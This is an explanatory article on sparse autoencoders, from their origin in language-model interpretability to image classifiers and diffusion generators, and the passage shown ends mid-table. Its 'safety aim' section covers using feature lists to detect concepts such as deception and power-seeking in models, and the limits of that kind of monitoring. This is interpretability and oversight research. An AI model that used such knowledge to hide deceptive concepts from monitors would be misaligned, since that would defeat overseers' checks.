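# The spread of sparse autoencoders from language-model safety research to other fields

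## What a sparse autoencoder does and why safety researchers built it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another, usually much larger, network. For each piece of input, it rewrites that activity as a short list of active features from a dictionary that may hold thousands or millions. Researchers then try to name what each feature represents, such as Arabic script or bugs in computer code.

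AI safety researchers developed the modern form of the sparse autoencoder in 2023 and 2024 for language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. Machine-learning researchers had earlier used the same name differently, for networks that learn from raw data. The safety researchers wanted to look inside a model to see what concepts it works with, since its answers might not show them. Since then, researchers have applied the method to image classifiers, image generators, protein and genome models, recommender systems and medical imaging, while some of the safety teams that promoted it have lowered their expectations.

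### Activations, neurons and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, which later layers use. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes one activation per token at every layer. In many layers, each number in the vector corresponds to one unit, called a neuron, so the obvious way to interpret a network is to look at which inputs make each neuron fire.

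Some neurons respond to one concept, but many respond to several. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in an older image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It also describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and call a unit monosemantic if it responds to a single concept.

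The leading explanation in 2022 was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in the space of activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that this can happen in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a network to compress artificial lists of concept strengths, most of them zero, into shorter vectors and then reconstruct the lists. In one experiment, each list covered 20 concepts and the vector had 5 dimensions. The network stored only the five most important concepts when all of them were usually present. As the concepts became rarer, it stored more than five, at first by giving pairs of them exactly opposite directions.

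The drawback is interference, where a strong signal along one direction looks like a weak signal along its neighbours. Rare concepts seldom occur together, so they interfere little, and a nonlinear step can filter out small errors. In the same experiments, a purely linear network never represented concepts beyond the top five. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and later researchers contested the hypothesis itself.

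One response to superposition is to train models without it. Bricken and colleagues tried this, even with networks in which only one neuron could fire at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with an example. Suppose a neuron can only be on or off, and four equally likely, mutually exclusive contexts A, B, C and D each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. The ambiguous neuron gives the lower loss, so training favours it. The other option was to look for the concept directions in a model that had already been trained.

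### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder takes an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers and computes $m$ feature strengths, where $m$ is usually larger than $d$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_{\text{enc}}$ a vector of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

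$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction in activation space, and the set of these directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, averaged over millions or billions of activations:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the total strength of the active features multiplied by $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at zero, the SAE can use any number of features; a higher $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and worse reconstructions. The network could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) prevents this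 by fixing every direction at length one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.

An SAE is trained without labels telling it which concepts to look for, and its loss contains no term for whether a person could understand a feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) write that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovery of any particular structure has to be tested separately.

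Four ways of enforcing sparsity recur throughout the later literature:

- The L1 (or ReLU) SAE uses the loss above. The penalty pushes weak features to zero, but it pushes on the strong ones too, so the strengths that survive come out too low.
- The TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest feature strengths for each input and sets the others to zero. It needs no penalty, and the number of active features is fixed in advance.
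- The BatchTopK SAE keeps the $n \times k$ largest strengths across a batch of $n$ inputs, so that one input can use more than $k$ features and another fewer.
- The JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, passes strengths above it unchanged and zeroes the rest. Its penalty counts active features instead of adding up their strengths. A count gives no usable slope to train on, so training relies on an approximate one.

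Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, brought TopK to large language models at OpenAI, partly because it avoids the shrinking and partly because a fixed $k$ makes SAEs easier to compare. But a fixed $k$ suits text poorly because some tokens carry far more information than others. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, let the number of features vary by token, and their SAE used a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. It reconstructed activations better than TopK on both language models tested. On the larger one, Google's Gemma 2 2B, it also reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU, but JumpReLU harmed the model's predictions less except at the sparsest setting. BatchTopK needs a change after training because the features it selects for one input depend on the other inputs in the batch.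 According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a single global threshold replaces the batch-wide selection, so the finished SAE works like a JumpReLU one.

### A worked example

Take an activation with only two numbers, $x = (1.2,\ 1.6)$, and a dictionary of three directions, each of length one:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (0,\ 1), \qquad d_3 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$$

For simplicity, the encoder here uses the directions themselves as weights, with no offsets. It takes the dot product of $x$ with each direction and gets 1.2 for the first, 1.6 for the second, and $1.2 \times 0.6 + 1.6 \times 0.8 = 2.0$ for the third. Keeping all three would give a weighted sum of (2.4, 3.2), twice the activation. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ keeps only the largest value, 2.0, and the decoder returns $2 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (1.2,\ 1.6)$, so one feature reconstructs the activation exactly.

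The two axis directions can also reconstruct the activation exactly, with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, but that takes two features. With only one of them, the closest reconstruction is $1.6 \times d_2 = (0,\ 1.6)$, which has a squared error of 1.44, compared with the activation's squared length of 4. The L1 penalty also favors the third direction, because its total strength is 2.0 rather than 2.8. But the penalty makes the strength too small. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the loss for strength $s$ on the third direction is $(2 - s)^2 + 0.2s$, which is lowest at $s = 1.9$ instead of the correct value of 2. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this shrinkage.

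The example also shows polysemanticity. Suppose the two axes are neurons and the third direction represents Korean text. Korean text then makes the neurons fire at 1.2 and 1.6, but each neuron also fires for the concept on its own axis, so one neuron's activation isn't enough to tell which concept is present.

The activation (1.2, 1.6) could have come from Korean text at strength 2, or equally from the first two concepts occurring together at strengths 1.2 and 1.6. The SAE chooses the explanation with fewer concepts, which is right if concepts are rare enough that the first two are less likely to occur together than Korean text is to occur alone. Bricken and colleagues point out that recovering a long sparse list from a short vector is the problem of compressed sensing, which is computationally intractable in its exact form. They chose a crude one-step encoder because it scales to billions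 of data points, and because a more sophisticated algorithm might find structure that the model itself could never use, since the model has nothing better than one step of the same kind.

### How a feature gets its name

Training gives each feature a number but no name. To name a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model and the SAE, collect the passages where the feature is strongest (its top-activating examples) and look for what they share. In one of Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, nearly all the top-activating examples for feature 31164353 mention the Golden Gate Bridge, so it is called the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

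Nobody can interpret a million features by hand, so researchers automated the work. Cunningham and colleagues gave a language model passages on which a feature was active and asked it to describe the feature. They then had a language model use only that description to predict the feature's strength on other passages. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. The first five entries in one of their dictionaries, which they had not selected for quality, included "legal terms and court case references" (0.19), words beginning with W (0.55), and "actions performed by a subject or object" (−0.11, worse than chance). On average, SAE features scored higher than individual neurons and the directions found by older statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last.

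Bricken and colleagues had a member of their team rate features and neurons without knowing which was which. He judged 412 samples, drawn from the whole range of activation strengths, across 162 features and neurons. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning he could form no hypothesis about what they responded to. The median for features was 12, on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. They also trained an SAE on a copy of the model with its weights shuffled, to test whether features describe the model or only the text. That SAE found plenty of features for single tokens, such as the word "file", but few others they could interpret.

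Naming a feature after its strongest examples can still mislead. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens that Bricken and colleagues used, and 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature is active. That share rises to 98% where the feature is strongly active and falls to 25% where it is barely active. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the same worry about the Golden Gate Bridge feature. By the post's rough reading of the published graph, the bridge correctly describes fewer than a tenth of the cases in which the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues had already reported that the feature responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. They answer this kind of worry by saying that strong activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour, which is a reasonable answer for someone explaining an output but less so for someone who wants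 a detector.

Gao and colleagues describe another problem. An earlier automated method gave a high score to the explanation "stop" for a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". That explanation covers every case in which the feature is active, but also many in which it is not. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat any feature's description as a hypothesis that needs testing, both on text that should activate the feature and on similar text that should not.

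Researchers can also test a feature's name by changing the feature and seeing how the model's output changes. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that responds to apostrophes, the prediction that fell most was the letter "s", as one would expect. Raising or lowering a feature's strength inside a running model is called steering. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest natural strength, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature has something to do with the bridge, but little evidence of how often it misses a mention of the bridge, which Templeton and colleagues said was harder to measure.

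### How researchers score an SAE

Nearly every paper reports L0 and variance explained. L0 is the average number of features active on one input, which is 1 in the worked example. Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, where 0% is no better than always guessing the average activation and 100% is perfect. Either is easy to improve at the expense of the other, so they are meaningful only together.

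The third number asks whether the part that the SAE misses matters to the model. Researchers replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction while the model runs, and measure how much worse its predictions become. Bricken and colleagues expressed this as the share of loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace it. Their main dictionary, with 4,096 features, recovered 79%, and their largest, with 131,072, recovered 94.5%.

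Gao and colleagues showed that these percentages overstate how well SAEs work in larger models, where zeroing the activations does so much harm that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Their largest SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by this formula. They preferred to estimate how much computation it would take to train a language model that predicts only as well as GPT-4 does with the SAE in place. The answer was 10% of the computation used to train GPT-4.

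Even perfect scores on all three would not prove that the features are meaningful. A dictionary with enough entries could have one near every activation and reconstruct each input with a single active feature. Gao and colleagues mention this limiting case and call the result completely structureless. They therefore added further tests, one of which used 61 yes-or-no classification tasks to check whether any single feature matched a concept that a good dictionary would be expected to contain. Larger dictionaries generally did better on this test.

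### From photographs to GPT-4

The mathematics is older than language models. In the 1990s the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a dictionary of patterns that could be combined, a few at a time, to rebuild small patches of natural photographs. The patterns they found were short edges at various positions and angles, much like those that certain cells in the visual cortex respond to. Cunningham and colleagues cite Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper for the general problem, called sparse dictionary learning, and note that finding concepts in superposition is the same problem with activations in place of photographs.

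Their own paper appeared in September 2023, from a group spread over EleutherAI (a non-profit research collective) and several small safety organisations. They worked on two small open models, with activations of 512 and 1,024 numbers. Besides the scores for descriptions, they showed that editing one specific behaviour, working out who receives the snack in a sentence like "Alice gave a snack to", took fewer changes with SAE features than with older decompositions.

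*Towards Monosemanticity* followed within weeks. Bricken and colleagues chose an even simpler model, with a single layer and 512 neurons, and trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activations. They also described feature splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. A dictionary with 512 entries had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, while one with 4,096 entries had three and one with 16,384 had many more. There is therefore no obviously correct count of the concepts in a model. Bricken and colleagues were hopeful about this, suggesting that a small dictionary might summarize a larger one.

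Researchers did not yet know whether a method that worked on a one-layer model would work on a commercial chatbot. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features for a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Many features were abstract. One responded to bugs in Python, C and Scheme code, such as a misspelling, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Others responded to one concept across several languages, and to pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text.

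In the largest of these dictionaries, 65% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. In a paper published the following month, Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 and reduced the dead share to 7% by using a better starting point for the weights and an extra loss term that revives dead features. They also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and they released code and a set of SAEs for a small open model.

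### The safety aim

Elhage and colleagues had stated the purpose in 2022, before any of these SAEs existed. They wanted reason to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people, and wrote that it was unclear how anyone could show this. A list of all the model's features would help, because researchers could then make claims that cover the whole model and check the list for problems nobody had thought to look for. Cunningham and colleagues called this hope "enumerative safety."

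Safety researchers hoped for a near-complete and accurate list of a model's concepts, in which people could find the dangerous ones. A search of the list can't find a dangerous concept that is missing from it. Accuracy matters because monitoring a feature gives false alarms if the feature is active on unrelated text, and false reassurance if it stays inactive on half the cases its name covers.

By mid-2024, Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They estimated that finding them in every layer would take much more computation than training the model had. The method can also find many interesting features and still miss an important one. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that nobody had shown it can find a concept chosen in advance, or all the concepts in even a limited area such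 as safety.

Accuracy looked better, at least for strong activations of features the researchers had picked out. Templeton and colleagues did find the kinds of features that safety researchers had hoped for, such as those for lying, power-seeking, security holes in code and making biological weapons. But a model trained on a wide range of text will have concepts for all of these whether or not it ever acts on them. Elhage and colleagues had anticipated this, and thought a useful guarantee would have to be subtler, for instance that no deception feature takes part in certain computations. Establishing that would require both a list of features and a map of how they affect one another. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the mere existence of their features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

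## Image classifiers and vision encoders, from 2024

Researchers began training SAEs on image models within a year of *Towards Monosemanticity*. They used the same equations as language-model researchers, but each activation represented part of an image instead of a fragment of text.

### From tokens to patches

Most of the image models in this work are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of square patches and computes one activation per patch at every layer, just as a language model computes one per token. It also computes an activation for a class token, which collects information from all the patches. Older convolutional networks produce a similar grid of activations, one for each region of the image.

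Two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2, appear repeatedly in this research. Both are vision encoders, which turn an image into vectors that other software uses, for instance to classify the image or to let a chatbot describe it. CLIP was trained on images paired with captions, and it places an image and a matching caption close together in a shared space. DINOv2 was trained on images alone.

An SAE trained on class tokens gives one list of features for the whole image, while one trained on patches gives a list for each patch, so researchers can highlight where a feature is active. They can often make a first guess at what a feature represents from a grid of its top-activating images with the active patches highlighted. The guess can easily be wrong, because one patch usually has several properties at once. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows two features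 with nearly identical top images, one tracking whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is.

Researchers also have quick ways to name an image feature. They can see which classes activate it in ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labeled training photographs in 1,000 classes. With CLIP, they can also look for the words whose vectors lie closest to the feature's direction. However, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on shared image-text spaces like CLIP's and found that most concepts belong to either images or text, with links between them. If so, the word nearest to an image feature may name its counterpart in text, which might not cover the same things.

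### The first applications

Which application to vision came first depends on what counts as one. In 2013 Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey used a forerunner of the TopK SAE to learn representations of images. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (June 2023), Fel and colleagues recast the existing methods for extracting concepts from a network as dictionary learning and included a sparse autoencoder among them. The paper appeared three months before Cunningham and colleagues published theirs on language models.

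An April 2024 forum post by Hugo Fry is the earliest work here that set out to apply the language-model method to images. Fry trained an SAE on a CLIP vision transformer using ImageNet and published a web app for browsing the features.

In June 2024, Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied SAEs to the older classifier that contains the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. Other researchers had already found a family of curve detectors among InceptionV1's neurons, each responding to curves at a particular angle, with gaps in the range of angles. Gorton's SAEs found additional curve detectors that fill gaps in the family. This is stronger evidence than a set of good-looking top examples, because the earlier study had established what a missing detector should look like before anyone trained the SAE. A 2025 follow-up, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using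 k sparse autoencoders*, examines how the parallel branches inside the network's layers specialise.

In July 2024, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues built a classifier from SAE features in *Discover-then-Name*. The classifier is a concept bottleneck, which describes an image in terms of named concepts, then uses a linear layer to choose the class from those concepts alone. Earlier bottlenecks generally needed someone to choose the concepts in advance. Rao and colleagues instead trained an SAE on CLIP, named its features automatically, and used the same features for several classification datasets.

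Fry used one activation per image, as did Rao and colleagues. Gu and colleagues trace the move to patch activations to a December 2024 paper by Lim and colleagues and to *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025) by Stevens, Chao and colleagues.

### Editing patches to test a feature

Stevens and colleagues tested whether a feature's name was accurate by editing the feature, as Cunningham and colleagues did with their apostrophe feature. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on patch activations from a CLIP model. When a user marks patches of an image, such as the wing of a blue jay, the software sums each feature's strength over those patches and shows other images in which the strongest features are active. For the wing, those images suggested a "blue feathers" feature.

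To test the name, they encode each patch's activation $x$, change the strength of feature $i$ from $f_i$ to $f_i'$, and decode the result as $\hat{x}'$. Then they add back the original reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$. Because the decoder is a weighted sum, everything except the edited feature cancels:

$$x' = (x - \hat{x}) + \hat{x}' = x + (f_i' - f_i)\, d_i$$

The edit shifts a patch's activation along one dictionary direction, and the SAE's reconstruction errors do not distort the result. When Stevens and colleagues reduced "blue feathers", the predicted class changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. Another test used a classifier that labels each patch of a scene from DINOv2's activations. When they suppressed a "sand" feature in all patches at once, the labels of the sandy patches changed to "earth, ground" or "water", and those of the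 other patches barely changed.

They also compared what the two encoders had learned. One CLIP feature was active on images of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another was active on crashed cars, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. They found no equivalent of either in DINOv2 and concluded that captions taught CLIP concepts that DINOv2 did not learn from images alone. That is plausible, but they started with CLIP features and searched DINOv2 for the closest match, and an SAE can lack a feature for a concept that the model does have. Most of their evidence is examples they found by hand.

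### One experiment from start to finish

Sharma (2026) ran the same kind of test with counts and controls in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*. The model was ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, which Sharma fine-tuned on photographs of 70 aircraft families. It identified the correct family for 92.2% of the test images.

Near its end, the network represents each image as a 7 × 7 grid of activation vectors, each with 768 numbers. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 features on these activations, using an L1 penalty, and it explained 99.78% of the variance. For each feature, he kept the 50 test-image patches where it was strongest. He chose eight features that looked meaningful, including ones that responded to fuselage windows on airliners and the struts between a biplane's wings.

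None of the eight matched a single aircraft part cleanly. One mostly showed rear landing gear and sometimes engines, but all 50 of its top patches came from Boeing 737s, so "Boeing 737" would be about as good a name for it as "rear landing gear".

Sharma then tested the features in two ways. First, he blurred the 3 × 3 block of grid positions around a feature's strongest patch, using a random block from the same image as a control. Second, he left the image unchanged, set the feature to zero at all 49 positions, and ran the rest of the network. The control for this test was a random feature, and he measured every change against the SAE's ordinary reconstruction.

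| | Blur the feature's region | Blur a random region | Set the feature to zero | Set a random feature to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the correct class's score | 4.503 | 1.074 | 0.098 | 0.000 |
| Fall in the correct class's probability | 0.321 | 0.060 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Images whose predicted class changed | 22.0% | 4.5% | 0% | 0% |

The features pointed to regions that the classifier relies on, although the control is fairly easy to beat, since a random block may fall on sky. But removing a feature itself changed no predictions. Sharma attributes this to the classifier spreading its evidence over many features and positions. The SAE's near-perfect reconstruction may also contribute, if it comes from many features together representing each patch.

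The blue jay result looks less general compared with Sharma's. Stevens and colleagues chose a bird that differs from the closest competing class mainly in colour, which is the kind of case where a single feature is most likely to change the classification. Sharma's test is also limited, because it covers eight hand-picked features in one model.

### Stable, shared and nested dictionaries

Small changes in an SAE's training data can produce a substantially different dictionary. Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, compared five dictionary-learning methods on four vision models and found that the older methods were more stable than SAEs but reconstructed activations less well. Entries in an ordinary SAE's dictionary can point anywhere in the space, so Fel and colleagues required each entry to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to one. This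 keeps entries within the region the data covers, and it reduced the instability. The constraint applies only to the decoder, so it can be combined with TopK or JumpReLU.

A second problem is that two models have two separate dictionaries, which is why Stevens and colleagues had to search DINOv2 by hand for a match to each CLIP feature. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, train one list of features for several models at once. If $Z$ holds the feature strengths for a set of images, each model $j$ has its own decoder $D^{(j)}$, and training asks the same $Z$ to reconstruct every model's activations:

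$$\hat{A}^{(j)} = Z\, D^{(j)} \quad \text{for every model } j$$

Feature 500 then means the same entry in every model, and researchers can compare directly which models use it.

Nested dictionaries deal with the choice of dictionary size by training several sizes at once. Researchers working on language models proposed them in 2024 as Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian dolls, and Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek applied them to CLIP in 2025. The features have a fixed order, and the training loss adds up the reconstruction errors from using only the first $m$ features, for several values of $m$. In a dictionary of 16,000 features, these values might be 1,000, 3,000, 7,000 and 16,000. The first 1,000 features have to reconstruct the activation alone, which favours broad concepts, and the later ones fill in detail.

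### The Monosemanticity Score

Deciding which dictionary is better requires a number for how coherent a feature is. The score that vision researchers have since adopted comes from Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They reasoned that a feature represents one concept if the images that activate it resemble one another. To compute the score for feature $k$, they run a large set of images through the model and rescale the feature's strengths to lie between 0 and 1, giving $\tilde{a}_n^k$ for image $n$. A separate vision encoder, DINOv2 in most of their tests, supplies the similarity $s_{nm}$ between images $n$ and $m$, which is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, where a pair counts for more if both images activate the feature strongly:

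$$\mathrm{MS}^k = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n^k\, \tilde{a}_m^k\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n^k\, \tilde{a}_m^k}$$

The equation in the preprint divides by the number of image pairs instead of by the total weight, which doesn't fit the reported scores of up to 1. Suppose a feature is at full strength on 10 of 1,000 images and inactive on the rest, and each pair of those 10 has a similarity of 0.9. The printed equation gives about 0.00008, while the weighted average gives 0.9.

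In a study with 1,000 questions, 71 participants saw two grids of 16 top-activating images and chose the grid whose images were more alike. Their choices agreed with the score 79.0% of the time, ranging from 55.7% when the two grids' scores were within 0.1 of each other to 93.5% when they were 0.8 to 0.9 apart. This supports the score as a measure of similarity among a feature's top-activating images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) examines the separate question of whether a feature matches a concept that people have labelled.

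Pach and colleagues then compared the best-scoring unit at several layers of CLIP. The best original neuron scored 0.01. An SAE no wider than the layer reached between 0.57 and 0.73, and a nested one reached between 0.82 and 0.86 but explained two or three points less of the variance. Part of the gap comes from sparsity. An ordinary neuron has a nonzero value on almost every image, so the rescaling gives weight to almost every pair, and the neuron's score is close to the average similarity of two arbitrary images.

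Maximum scores also make large dictionaries look better than they are. When the dictionary had 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, the best feature scored 1.00 at every layer, but a feature active on only two near-identical photographs could score the same. Scores across the whole dictionary rose until it was four times as wide as the layer, then fell.

Averages are more informative, and *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) reports them. On ImageNet, a TopK SAE with $k = 32$ on CLIP had an average score of 0.498, while one with $k = 128$ on a vision transformer trained only to classify averaged 0.155. Adding a penalty to TopK raised these averages. The penalty weakens features that fall just outside the top $k$ for a given image, so that each feature is strong only where it is among the top $k$. With $k = 32$, it raised the average on the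 classification model from 0.346 to 0.474 without harming reconstruction, and on CLIP from 0.498 to 0.526.

### What researchers used the features for

One use is to find and remove spurious cues, properties that happen to correlate with the right answer in the training data. Joseph and colleagues (2025) did this in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, using CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. They suppressed CLIP features for blond hair, and gender classification improved.

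Pach and colleagues steered LLaVA, a chatbot that processes images with CLIP's encoder, without changing its language model. They gave it a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they increased the activation of a "pencil" feature in the encoder, its poems shifted towards pencils until they were about nothing else. Setting a "knife" feature to a negative value removed the knives from LLaVA's description of a cutting board but left the strawberries.

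They also measured the effect across 1,000 features by asking for a one-word description of the white image and comparing the word with the feature's top images. The average similarity rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, a random class name scores 0.185 and the correct one 0.283. Gu and colleagues cite 2026 work by Park and colleagues, who edited sparse features to reduce object hallucination, the tendency of such chatbots to describe things that aren't in the picture.

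Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, tried to make CLIP a better classifier without labels. For each image, they strengthened all the active features by the same factor and added the resulting change to the original activation. Accuracy rose on all nine datasets. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where accuracy went from 63.96% to 68.08%.

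It is less clear that the features are responsible. Chatzoudis and colleagues prove that their edit is equal to

$$x + \alpha\,(x - b) + \alpha\,(\hat{x} - x)$$

where $b$ is roughly the average activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The last term is the SAE's reconstruction error. With a perfect SAE it would vanish, and the method would simply push each image away from the average one, which requires no SAE.

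The individual features mattered more in another experiment by Chatzoudis and colleagues, where using the true labels of similar images to choose which features to strengthen gave gains of up to 21.44 points. They conclude that the features most useful for reconstructing an image often differ from those most useful for classifying it.

Researchers also hoped that SAE features would hold up better than the original activations on unfamiliar kinds of images. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained linear classifiers on ImageNet photographs and tested them on new photographs, sketches, deliberately difficult images and artistic renditions. Classifiers using SAE features beat those using the original activations in only 5 of 12 comparisons across three models and four test sets, though Olson and colleagues present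 the results as a win for SAEs. On DINOv2, the SAE classifier scored 3.6 points higher on the difficult images and 8.8 points lower on the artistic ones.

Olson and colleagues' other result is more encouraging for interpretation. WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, groups ImageNet's classes into broader categories such as whales and woodwind instruments. The researchers looked for features that were active on nearly all the classes in one category and on nothing outside it. Of 491,520 SAE features across all of DINOv2's layers, 479 passed, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the 61,440 original neurons. The SAE features capture some categories that individual neurons don't, though only about 0.1% of them passed the test.

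### What vision research added

Much of the method came from work on language models. Stevens and colleagues followed Templeton and colleagues in how they trained their autoencoders and in adding back the reconstruction error, and Pach and colleagues used BatchTopK. Vision researchers contributed the highlighted patches, the use of CLIP's shared image-text space to name features, the score based on image similarity, and the restriction of dictionary entries to averages of real data.

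Gu and colleagues made edits visible by strengthening or weakening a feature in the patch activations and using a decoder network to turn the edited activations back into an image. To check whether this helps people understand features, they gave a language model some evidence about a feature and asked which of two new images would activate it more, so guessing scores 50%. For features of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, on a dataset of North American birds, a written description gave 62.8% accuracy. The top-activating images gave 66.3%, adding images on which the feature is inactive raised that to 73.0%, and adding the edited pictures raised it to 74.8%. The edited pictures added one or two points across the bird and car datasets and made little difference on ImageNet. The low score for written descriptions matters more, because most SAE papers give readers only a short name for each feature.

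In *ClasSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) use class labels to train an SAE. Someone who wants a model to forget a category, or to stop relying on a known attribute, can already name the concept, but would have to train an ordinary SAE first and then hope that some feature matches it. *ClasSAE* adds a table of how strongly each feature belongs to each class. The table's total is fixed, so a feature can't belong strongly to every class. For each training image, the loss is lower when a larger share of the active features belong to the image's class. On CLIP's ImageNet activations, the finished table agreed closely with one they estimated afterwards from held-out images, and it could predict classes without a separate classifier. Because the labels cover only the dataset's classes, the method is more useful for removing a known concept than for discovering an unexpected one.

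## Image generators, from 2024

Editing a feature in an image generator changes the picture, rather than a label or score as in a classifier, so researchers can see what the feature does. By early 2025 they were using SAEs to stop generators from producing particular objects and styles.

Most current image generators are diffusion models. Engineers train them by adding random noise to images and having a network learn to predict the noise. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, often over 20 to 50 steps, guided by a text prompt. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which the layout formed in the first steps, then the content, and finally the materials and style. The network uses the same weights at every step, so the same layer does different work at different steps, and a dictionary that suits its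 activations at one step may not suit them at another.

### SDXL Turbo

Surkov and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by choosing SDXL Turbo, which can generate an image in a single step. It is a distilled version of Stable Diffusion XL, trained to imitate the slower model in one to four steps. Its network is a U-Net, which shrinks its working copy of the image to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again. Along the way, 11 transformer blocks bring in information from the prompt.

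Surkov and colleagues trained SAEs on the four blocks that affected the picture most. They recorded each block's update (its output minus its input) so that the features would describe what that block contributes. They collected one update per block for each cell of a 16 × 16 grid, which came to 384 million per block over 1.5 million prompts. Their best SAEs were TopK SAEs with 5,120 features, 160 of them active in each cell.

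They first switched features on and off by hand in an app that let them paint a feature onto part of a picture. The blocks seemed to specialize. They then counted which blocks supplied the features that mattered for different kinds of edit:

| Block | Apparent role from edits by hand | Kinds of edit for which it supplied the most features |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 (shrinking half) | Overall composition | None |
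| mid.0 (coarsest grid) | Unclear | None |
| up.0.0 (enlarging half) | Details | Objects, content and pose |
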